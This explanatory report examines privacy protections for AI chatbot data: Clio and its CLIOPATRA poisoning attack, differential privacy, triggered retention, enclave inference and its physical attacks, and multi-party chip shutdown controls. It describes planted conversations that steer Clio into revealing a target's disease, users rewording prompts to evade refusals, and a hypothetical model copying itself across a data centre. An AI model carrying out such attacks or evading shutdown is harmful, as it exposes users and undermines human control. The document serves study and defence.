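In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a few facts about a target and adds conversations designed to manipulate how Clio groups and describes the target's conversations. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations into samples of 1,000 real ones from a public collection, and the attacker had to discover each target's disease.

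When the copy ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom succeeded in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for guessing from those facts alone. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description gave the disease away, answered for 17 per cent of targets and was right every time. Larger samples gave better protection. Among 100,000 conversations, the cautious attack worked on only 2 per cent of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Across four families of models, 163 descriptions gave away a disease, and the auditing model flagged none of them.

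Anthropic has started to share results from Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved people giving Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

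Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations but that it would hardly be worth the effort, because the attacker would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and the planted text would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers and their acquaintances could know the design beforehand. They think Clio's privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, potentially millions.

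For most users, Anthropic is probably right about the odds. A government that can serve an order on Anthropic would not need the attack, since it could demand the conversation directly. The attack is more useful to a government with no legal power over the company. Such a government might have the patience and money to run thousands of accounts to learn about one exile.

### A mathematical limit

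Clio's protections depend on models following their instructions. *Differential privacy* instead sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. It requires that, for every possible result,

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two cases swapped. P means probability and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, such as one in 100,000. At an epsilon of 1, having the person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At an epsilon of 0 it would make no difference, but then the results would say nothing about anybody.

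The usual way to meet the limit is to add random noise. Suppose 60 people, including the nurse, discussed a strike. The publisher picks a random number near 60, and each step away from 60 makes a number 2.7 times less likely to be picked. A result of 62 is two steps from 60 but three from 59, the true count without her, so it is 2.7 times as likely if she took part. A result of 55 is closer to 59, so it is 2.7 times as likely if she did not. No result can be more than 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. If her employer thought there was a 1 per cent chance that she was involved, the published figure could raise that to at most 2.7 per cent.

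### What Urania loses

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, applies this limit to summaries of chatbot use. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it measures each group's size, then drops groups that appear too small. For each sampled conversation, a model chooses up to five words from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the words, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most common words to the model that writes the description. Because that model never receives the conversations, an instruction planted in one can't make it repeat them.

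Each step that adds noise has its own epsilon, and the epsilons add up. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how much Urania's topics overlapped with those from a simplified version of Clio. The totals below include an epsilon of 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the word list.

| Setting | Total epsilon | Largest factor allowed | Topic overlap |
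|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 17 | About 24 million | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | About 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | About 3,000 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | About 148 | 0.078 |

Even the "high privacy" setting is far weaker than an epsilon of 1, and it loses most of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Model judges preferred Urania's summaries to the Clio-like ones in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio-like system filed this under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

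The factors in the table are worst cases, and noise can weaken a real attack even when epsilon is too large for the guarantee to mean much. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania with an epsilon of 25, which allows a factor of about 70 billion. With Claude models, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were correct still fell from 100 per cent to 48 per cent.

Strict privacy distorts results less when there is more data, because the noise does not grow with the number of conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. At that setting, any one conversation can change the probability of a given result by a factor of only about 1.04. For a single count, this would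 mean noise of about 25 conversations, which would make a count of 50 unreliable but hardly affect one of 5,000. A company with Google's traffic can therefore apply strict privacy with less loss of accuracy than a small developer can.

Researchers are also recovering some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) publishes an artificial table in which no row describes a real conversation. The table roughly preserves the statistics of the real conversations, including which attributes tend to occur together. An analyst could use it to find out which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. On a public collection of conversations, factual answers based on such tables were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier method.

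Urania's guarantee protects a single conversation, so it is much weaker for someone who has had many. At an epsilon of 1, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7, but these factors multiply, so ten conversations by the same person could change it by a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee also covers only the published summaries and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not address the risks of collecting the conversations in one place. A state with a warrant for the stored conversations would get them without any noise, so deleting the originals protects users from a state far more than adding noise to the summaries does.

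### The one account that aggregation hides

Safety teams often need to find a single dangerous user, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. Suppose a team wants an alarm that sounds nine times in ten if the hospital intruder's conversation is in the data, and one time in a thousand if it isn't. At an epsilon of 1, the intruder's conversation can raise the chance of an alarm from 1 in 1,000 to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. Reaching nine in ten would take a 900-fold increase, which requires an epsilon of about 6.8, and a system that loose could expose the nurse just as clearly.

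Clio's minimum group sizes have a similar effect. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it therefore skips the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this a "different version of Clio" and says only a small number of authorised staff can see its results. Designated reviewers can then open flagged conversations in a secure environment. The 2024 paper adds that Anthropic takes no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone, and that it excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

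The link back to accounts lets investigators act on the patterns Clio finds. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. The research version could have shown investigators the group, but not which accounts to remove.

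So a company rule about who may look, and for what purpose, protects people from being traced through Clio. Anthropic is still able to trace them, and a valid legal order could override the rule. If an agency asked for every account in the group "letters about unpaid wages", an American judge might well reject the demand as too broad, but Anthropic could not truthfully answer that its software was unable to find those accounts.

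### Keeping logs only when a detector fires

Under *triggered retention*, the company deletes each conversation once the model has answered, unless a detector finds signs of a particular kind of misuse. This is meant to give safety teams the individual records they need while keeping very few. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar system in *Position* for cloud companies that serve models. An automated system would keep and inspect specific logs only when a high-precision detector indicated, for example, work on a dangerous pathogen. High precision means that most of what the detector flags is real misuse.

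The company has to choose the threshold at which the detector flags a conversation. The figures below are invented and assume 10 million innocent conversations, 100 dangerous ones, and a detector that scores each from 0 to 100.

| Keep the log if the score is at least | Dangerous conversations kept | Dangerous conversations missed | Innocent conversations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 100,000 |
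| 80 | 80 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 95 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 catches 30 more dangerous conversations and stores 4,900 more innocent ones, or about 163 for each additional dangerous one. Lowering it to 50 catches another 15 and stores more than 6,000 additional innocent conversations for each. Even that setting deletes 99 per cent of the innocent conversations, which is a large improvement on keeping everything for 30 days. But "high precision" is a demanding standard when misuse is so rare. Even at 95, the strictest setting here, two-thirds of the stored conversations are innocent. To bring that share below a tenth while catching the same 50 dangerous conversations, the detector could wrongly keep no more than five conversations out of 10 million.

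Goemans and colleagues propose combining signals before anyone inspects the raw logs. A suspicious text might count only if the customer's computing use had also jumped and the verified customer had no legitimate reason for both. If a jump accompanied 80 per cent of the dangerous conversations in the middle row and 1 per cent of the innocent ones, the company would keep 64 dangerous conversations and 50 innocent ones. That is more dangerous conversations and fewer innocent ones than under the strictest threshold. However, Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially workable.

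A patient attacker can also spread the work over twenty harmless-looking conversations. If the detector flags only the last one, the company will have already deleted the other nineteen. A running risk score for each account would help, but nobody could check it without the deleted text.

Triggered retention mainly protects past conversations from a state. Police with a warrant can get only what the detector kept, although a government could press the company to lower the detector's threshold so that it keeps more conversations in future. Triggered retention also sacrifices less safety than deleting everything. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's account, so a system of this kind would probably have kept the conversations that led to the flag.

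### What totals reveal about a region or a minority

A state can learn something useful without names. Tamkin and colleagues compared subjects across languages and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than usual to be about care for the elderly. That finding is harmless, but the same comparison could show which political subjects concern a minority. Clio does not support analysis by geography, although language is often a good substitute. In tests, it was nearly as accurate in Catalan, Georgian and Armenian as in English. Tucker-Ray and colleagues published the volume of Gemini image conversations by both country and language.

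Suppose the number of conversations about strikes in a regional language rose from 5,000 to 15,000 in a week. A ministry that saw the increase could send police to the region before anybody had walked out. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it adds enough noise to hide whether any one person took part, but not enough to hide the increase. Noise strong enough to hide an increase of that size would also hide most of what researchers want to know.

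Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk to "group privacy". Anthropic's rules for the 2026 pilot treat revealing something sensitive about a small, identifiable group, such as one local congregation, as a harm. The rules do not treat conclusions about large anonymous populations as a harm, and they leave other concerns about groups to the people who design and approve each study. This is sensible for academic research, since a study that revealed nothing about any group would be pointless. But it protects people less well against a state, because the protection depends on who approves the studies.

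Readers can also recover small groups by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. The system withholds the last category because it is too small, but the one remaining conversation must be in it. The noise in tables that preserve combinations of attributes, like those of Chen and colleagues, protects them against this. But such tables would make it easier to sort a large population by language and subject after publication, when the developer can no longer control what people use them to find out.

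A developer could refuse to tabulate political topics by language. That would keep such a table out of its published results, but a government could still order the developer to run the study as long as the developer stores the conversations.

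## Processing and checking conversations inside sealed hardware

A developer that deletes every conversation after answering it can still read the text for a moment, so a court or a minister could order it to start keeping copies. Several companies have tried to close this gap by building AI services whose conversations they cannot read at all. They run the model in an *enclave*, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. (Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment.)

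The text is unencrypted inside the enclave so that the model can process it. Computing on text that stays encrypted throughout is possible, but far too slow for a chatbot. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for running models in enclaves, cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens (fragments of words) a second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes.

### How an enclave answers a question

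In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a chatbot in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app whose conversations "not even Meta" can read, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026). It runs on Private Processing, a system Meta first used for tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains the route a question takes. Suppose the nurse asks about her unpaid overtime:

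1. Her phone gets an anonymous credential, which shows that a genuine WhatsApp user is asking but not which one.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. Fastly sees her internet address but can't read the request, and Meta gets the request without the address.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys and sends the phone the public one, together with an attestation from its AMD processor. The phone checks AMD's signature. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has logged the fingerprints of the enclave's software. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing more.
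4. The phone encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it. The model answers, and the enclave encrypts the answer for the phone.
5. The enclave keeps neither. It has no memory of the conversation, so the phone sends the earlier messages again with each new question.

Some features skip the relay once the system has picked an enclave, and Meta may then see the user's internet address. Some text also leaves the enclave by design. If the nurse asks about this week's strike, the model may write a web search and send it in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits these searches to 100 characters each and five per question, does not link them to her, and lets her turn them off. A state could still order Meta to record them. Police who seize her phone can read whatever is still stored on it, although incognito chats disappear by default.

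Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar system, announced in 2024, which uses Apple's own chips to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers have no remote login, even for engineers repairing a fault, and they change their storage key at every restart, which makes any data left there unreadable. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged the design far better than many others. It added that Apple could keep its promise to retain no trace of a request only if Apple did not also train models on the data.

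### What outsiders can inspect

Google introduced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google also promises that only the user can see the data. The three companies give outsiders different ways to check this promise.

| | Apple | Meta | Google, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Every production version, open to anyone within 90 days | Program files, open to researchers Meta considers eligible | Fingerprints, though outside auditors could see the code |
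| Log of versions | Apple's, built so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed | Cloudflare's, a simple list that Cloudflare has to keep honestly | Google's |
| What the user's device checks | That the software is in the log | That the software is in the log | That the server holds a key Google gives only to machines that pass its internal check |
| Closed to outsiders | Most source code | Models and their standing instructions | Attestation evidence, which Google planned to open later |

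Apple's arrangement requires the least trust, because anyone can examine the software and the phone connects only to servers running it. Google's users have to trust Google's internal check. *OpenPcc* calls the system's assurances "difficult to verify".

Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system, and the review was published as *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers found that the timing of traffic through the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once that an attacker would struggle to pick out one of them. That may well be right, but users have no evidence for it beyond Google's own statement.

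### Catching misuse that the operator cannot read

Developers cannot do most of their current monitoring without reading the conversations. In eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, the security researcher Alan Woodward says that what people ask an AI should stay private, but warns that nobody may be accountable for its answers. A developer has roughly four ways to deal with misuse inside an enclave, and the ones that catch more misuse also let more information out.

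| Method | What leaves the enclave | What a legal order could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Only the reply to the user | Whatever is still on the user's phone |
| A classifier says yes or no | Nothing, if the verdict only blocks the reply; otherwise one flag | The flags, with names if the company links them to accounts |
| The enclave counts flags per account | The account's number, once it passes a limit | A list of those accounts, with their payment details |
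| The enclave releases text under a fixed rule | Conversations that meet the rule | Those conversations, and the account if the release identifies it |

Incognito Chat relies on the chatbot's refusals. Meta's head of WhatsApp, Will Cathcart, said the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely" (Clawdbytes' *Meta launches WhatsApp incognito mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (2026)). Users also can't upload or generate images, which rules out one serious kind of abuse.

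But an enclave that keeps no data also keeps no record of failed attempts. Suppose the model refuses the hospital intruder 95 per cent of the time. If he starts a new chat after each refusal and rewords the question, he has about a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer within 20 attempts, and nobody at Meta will see him trying. Meta also won't notice if people start sharing a phrase that gets past the model's refusals, unless somebody reports it.

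A separate classifier in the enclave could catch some of what the model misses. Meta's system can run classifiers, and it hides even the amount of traffic to them so that Meta's staff can't guess the result. The result can block a reply, but to close the intruder's account, Meta would have to receive the result and know whose it is, which the anonymous credential was meant to prevent. Cryptographers have designed credentials that a service can cancel after misuse without learning who held them. These would let Meta shut the intruder out, but Meta still couldn't tell the hospital or the police who he was.

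Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if the company can keep changing the question. Twenty answers are enough to pick one possibility out of a million.

Counting flags before reporting an account protects innocent people here too. If 10 million honest users had 20 conversations each, a classifier with a one-in-a-thousand error rate would flag about 200,000 of them at least once, but about 11 at least three times. If the enclave reported accounts only after three flags, a police force that demanded the list would get the accounts of about 11 honest users and the real attackers, but none of the text of their conversations. However, the enclave would need a lasting memory of each account, and Apple and Meta deliberately left that out of their systems.

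If the enclave also released the conversations that led to the third flag, a reviewer could tell whether the user was writing a novel or planning a murder. This comes closest to ordinary safety monitoring. But the system must store the first two conversations until the third flag. Even if they are encrypted, a state could order the company to write new enclave software that decrypts them sooner.

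*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027, and argues that no subpoena could then compel disclosure of users' queries. This is true of a system that stores nothing and relies only on the model's refusals for safety, but it becomes less true with each safety measure that reports something to the company.

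### Anthropic's research on confidential inference

Anthropic explored enclaves in 2025, partly to protect models from theft. A thief cannot use an encrypted model without the key, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a key server that would release the key only to a machine that had passed attestation. Preventing theft matters for safety because a developer cannot shut down a stolen copy.

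Anthropic's plan protects users less completely than Apple's and Meta's systems do. A prompt arrives encrypted, but an Anthropic server decrypts it, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again before sending it to a small sealed program called the loader. Unless Anthropic also seals that server, it could run its usual safety checks on the prompt there, but it could also be legally ordered to hand the prompt over. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, includes a stricter option in which the user's device encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it, as in Apple's and Meta's.

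Anthropic also suggests that the loader might one day refuse to run the model without "a signature from a safety classifier". A thief who got into Anthropic's network then couldn't use the model there without the safety check, and the classifier's result would not have to leave the sealed system. Anthropic describes this as early research and does not promise a product.

### Who chooses the classifier's targets

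The same classifier program can detect talk of bomb-making or plans for a labor strike, depending on its weights. Developers have to update the weights often because attackers change their methods. Whoever controls the updates could make the classifier flag political speech without changing anything else in the enclave.

Meta's log already has separate entries for the thresholds of its "integrity" checks, an integrity database and a list of trending topics. These entries show how an operator can update the rules separately from the program. Nothing suggests that Meta uses them for anything sinister, and a chatbot may need a list of trending topics for ordinary reasons. NCC Group's auditors (2025) also examined a model called "Output Guard" in Meta's message-summary feature. Meta keeps its models private, so a researcher can see that one has changed but not what the new one checks for.

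Meta would have good reason to keep a classifier secret, because attackers could practise against a published copy until something got through. Publication would also help less than it does for ordinary software, since nobody can tell what a classifier flags by reading its weights. Researchers would have to test it on examples, such as strike leaflets, and see whether it flagged them.

Apple ran into this problem in August 2021, when it announced a plan to find child abuse images among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare each photo with fingerprints of known images. The plan used cryptography instead of an enclave to enforce a fixed rule for release, under which Apple could read nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Employees would then check the matching photos and report any abuse to NCMEC. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging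 a given account at one in a trillion a year.

Critics objected that a phone cannot check what image a fingerprint came from, so if a government added the fingerprint of a protest poster, the phone would search for that too. Apple replied that it would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments, and that it would refuse demands to add anything else.

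That October, fourteen computer scientists and security researchers, several of whom had also written *Keys under doormats*, responded in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that scanning on phones searches everyone, whether or not they are suspected of anything, and that a government could extend it from abuse images to political material by changing the list. Apple's promise to refuse was a policy that a law could override. They also expected criminals to evade the scan and troublemakers to plant innocent-looking pictures that set it off. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The following year, one of its executives wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

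The comparison with enclaves is imperfect. A scanner on a phone could eventually search everything its owner keeps there, while a classifier in an enclave checks only what she sends to the chatbot. Most chatbot companies already scan that text with far fewer restrictions, so moving the scanner into an enclave would usually improve privacy. But a language classifier would be much more useful to a ministry looking for strikers, because it isn't limited to finding copies of particular pictures, as a list of image fingerprints is.

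### How public logs expose a change

Suppose a ministry secretly orders Meta to report conversations about strikes. Meta's engineers write a new version of the enclave software, but phones will reject it unless Cloudflare has logged its fingerprint. Anyone watching the log can then see that the software has changed, and eligible researchers can obtain the program files and look for the new function. Meta also can't easily target one union organiser with the altered version, because the system doesn't link requests to individual users.

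A *reproducible build* makes such changes easier for researchers to find. The company publishes its source code and exact instructions for compiling it, and anybody who follows them gets an identical program with an identical fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this because if only the company compiles the program, it could add a function that does not appear in the published code. Without a reproducible build, experts have to take the finished program apart and compare it with the source, which is slow.

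The log can reveal a change too late to help. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a new version, and Meta may withhold some security fixes for about as long, by which time a strike could be over. If the ministry's order affects only a private model, there may be no readable file to examine.

The log can also be bypassed through the user's app. Meta writes WhatsApp, which checks the attestation, and could be ordered to release an update that skips the check or copies the nurse's words before encrypting them. Cloudflare's log wouldn't show this change because it covers the enclave, not the phone. Researchers can inspect the app too, and might notice the change.

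Even prompt discovery doesn't stop a government that is willing to act openly. If parliament passes a law requiring the strike classifier, the log will only record that Meta complied. Users can then stop using the service, or Meta can withdraw it, as Apple did with its encrypted backups in Britain. Publicity mainly restrains governments that have something to lose from it, such as an election or a court case.

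### Physical attacks on enclaves

All of these checks assume that the chip's reports about itself are accurate. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermine this assumption and can be carried out with equipment a hobbyist could afford.

| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with older (DDR4) memory | Physical access to the server | About $50 |
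| WireTap | The attestation key of an older type of Intel enclave, also with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves on servers with newer (DDR5) memory, and attestation for Nvidia's AI chips | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |

TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for AI. Researchers took secret attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). They then used the keys to run AI software with no protection while it appeared to be sealed. A phone that checked such a server would find a valid signature and send its question to a machine whose owner could read it. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

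SC Media reported that Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem, and that both treat physical attacks as outside the scope of their enclaves' protection. Nvidia pointed to physical security in data centres as a way to reduce the risk. That is a reasonable defence against burglars, but enclaves are meant to keep the operator out, and physical security is a weaker defence against the company that owns the building or police with a warrant to enter it.

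Meta's system uses AMD and Nvidia chips and relies on guards, encrypted memory and anonymous routing. But Meta concedes that the memory of its Nvidia chips is not encrypted, and that researchers have sometimes bypassed enclaves with software alone. It says it would consider switching Private Processing off if a flaw weakened the system's guarantees and no fix was near. Meta announced Incognito Chat seven months after TEE.fail became public, so it evidently thinks its other defences are good enough.

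Anonymous routing makes a compromised enclave much less useful for spying on a particular person. If officials secretly controlled one server in 10,000 and requests were assigned to servers at random, someone who asked 1,000 questions would have about a 10 per cent chance of having even one reach that server. The officials would also have to recognise her from the text. They would still be able to collect a steady sample of strangers' conversations.

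Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the chip's report of which model ran. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, mentions mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a given output. These proofs slow the model down by several orders of magnitude, so for now the user has to trust the chip maker. A government could press AMD to vouch for a false enclave, and Meta's paper treats collusion with its chip suppliers as out of scope.

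Apple has begun to address this. In 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the servers use Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that any component that could leak user data must pass attestation through at least two independent suppliers, and that a permanent ledger lists every machine in the system. A key stolen from Intel's hardware, or surrendered by Intel, would not be enough to pass off a false server as genuine, although Apple alone still approves the software.

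## Dividing control among several parties

Because Apple alone controls the software on its newest servers, a government needs to press only one company. Off-switches and chip licences have the same weakness if a single organisation holds the key. Several researchers therefore want to divide control among several parties. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a very simple version, a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips might start a training run only after several parties had approved it, and cite the codes that lock nuclear weapons as a precedent. But the people who hold those codes normally serve in one chain of command, and dividing control over AI is useful against a state only if some of the keyholders don't answer to that state.

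### Signing with part of a key

A *threshold signature* is a digital signature that is valid only if a set number of keyholders take part. The toy chip maker with the secret number 7 signed the fingerprint 4 as 16. Suppose the maker gives 3 to Ana and 4 to Ben, then destroys the 7. Ana raises the fingerprint to the third power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 31. Ben does the same with the fourth power and gets 25. Multiplying their results gives 775, which leaves 16 when divided by 33, the same signature as before. Neither Ana nor Ben had to reveal their secret number to the other.

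Ana and Ben must both take part, but a key can also be shared so that any two of five people can sign. The maker can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and give each person one point on the line. Any two people can use their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. For three of five, the maker uses a curve that takes three points to determine. In practice the keyholders combine partial signatures, as Ana and Ben did, so nobody ever has the whole key.

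A chip can also count separate signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates, and accepts an update once enough different people have signed. Separate signatures show who approved the update, which a threshold signature usually doesn't. But a threshold signature needs only one public key, so it would suit a chip with the key wired into its circuits, such as the embedded off-switch.

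### How many keyholders can stop a chip

Suppose that a chip needs a new licence every week, that *n* people hold keys, and that *k* of them must sign. A party that controls *m* keyholders can keep the chip running if *m* is at least *k*. To stop it, the party must leave fewer than *k* others able to sign, so *m* must be at least *n* − *k* + 1. With five keyholders, this gives:

| Signatures required | Keyholders needed to keep it running | Keyholders needed to stop it | Accidental stops, if each keyholder misses one week in 20 |
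|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | One in about 640 years |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | One in about 17 years |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | One in about 10 months |

If a licence requires signatures from four of five keyholders, any two can stop the chips by refusing to sign. This helps if a model has started copying itself across a data centre and only two keyholders believe the evidence. If the licence requires only two signatures, they have to persuade two more keyholders to refuse. But a minister who wants to punish the developer and can coerce two keyholders can also shut it down under the four-signature rule, though not under the two-signature rule. The chip detects only missing signatures, not the reason for them, so no choice of *k*, the number required, can make an honest emergency shutdown easier without doing the same for the minister.

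A switch could instead require signatures to stop the chip, which would run until, say, three of the five keyholders signed a shutdown order. This doesn't remove the trade-off. If two signatures are enough to stop the chip, any two keyholders have the same power as under a licence that needs four signatures, which two can block by refusing to sign. But a stop order takes effect when it arrives, while a chip with a weekly licence may run for days after the keyholders refuse to renew it. Lost keys also do less immediate damage, because the chip keeps running when nobody signs.

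Whoever holds a stolen chip can block a stop order, so stop orders would suit a hosted model whose developer intends to obey. Expiring licences would work better for chips that might be stolen.

For a hosted model, the law could combine a low threshold for stopping it with a short time limit. Any two of five keyholders could stop the model for three days, after which it would restart unless four signed an extension. A minister who controlled two keyholders could then briefly disrupt a company but not close it, provided that the same pair couldn't order another stop on the same grounds. The drawback is that a dangerous model would be back online on the fourth day if only two keyholders recognised the danger.

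### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal divides control over the rules a chip enforces, not just over whether it runs. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple describe it in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, puts a *guarantee processor* in a sealed case with the AI chip, like the tamper-resistant meter proposed for counting a chip's operations. If somebody opens the case, the device erases its secret keys and may also destroy the chip.

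The guarantee processor checks agreed rules locally. One rule might stop a training run at 10²⁶ operations unless the model has passed a safety test. To enforce this, the processors on different chips have to share their counts. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by sending the data with a list of how many operations each chip performed, so that A's 2,000 are counted only once.

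This would make it much harder to disguise one large training run as dozens of small jobs. A developer could still save a partly trained model, reload it as "new data" and restart the count of operations. To prevent this, the processor could delay large amounts of outside data for three months unless an auditor had vouched for them. At 10²⁶ operations a run, a developer would then need more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

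In Dalrymple's original version, the chip would report nothing, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The chip's rules would also limit future rules, so that no update could make it start reporting. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, judge this probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't distinguish someone looking for a software flaw to repair from someone looking for one to exploit. Early devices would need physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. Defining "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to reject one is also very hard. They conclude that chips that let owners prove things about their work, with no forced updates, would best serve the spirit of the original. Such chips would protect privacy well, but they couldn't stop a dangerous training run by themselves.

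For chips that enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest different thresholds for different decisions. Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, would have to sign a new rule, so no state could impose one alone. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and chips without a valid set would lock. A majority of approvers could extend the existing rules, so one state could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

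With only three approvers, though, two could refuse the extension until the third gave in. Letting any one approver extend the rules would prevent this, but a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly renew the old ones for its own data centres. Worse, a state that had found a way to unlock its own chips could veto the repair. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce.

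### What flexHEG has to withstand, and what exists

Petrie and Aarne consider four kinds of use, with very different attackers:

| Use | Attacker | What the attacker might have |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company cheating in secret | A few trusted employees |
| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state cheating in secret | Hundreds of specialists, and perhaps a part in designing the device |
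| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Thousands of specialists, and time to unlock chips in bulk |
| Protecting a model from theft | An intruder or a disloyal employee | Access to a single device, which may be enough |

They also consider the possibility that a state plants a backdoor in the system to sabotage other countries' chips. They expect security to be imperfect but good enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. That seems attainable against a company that fears whistleblowers, but much more doubtful against a state, since Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best protective cases available today.

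Not much of this exists yet. One prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, and companies have been working on software that uses existing enclaves to record how a model was trained. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divided the remaining work into six smaller problems, not all of them fully solved. Ansari rates flexHEG as needing research and development, and found no prototype of a chip that waits for several parties to approve a training run. The open questions he lists include who chooses the keyholders and what to do if one doesn't answer.

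Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, which could be deployed in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing hardware. Building it into new chips and waiting for them to replace the old ones would take roughly four to eight years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable.

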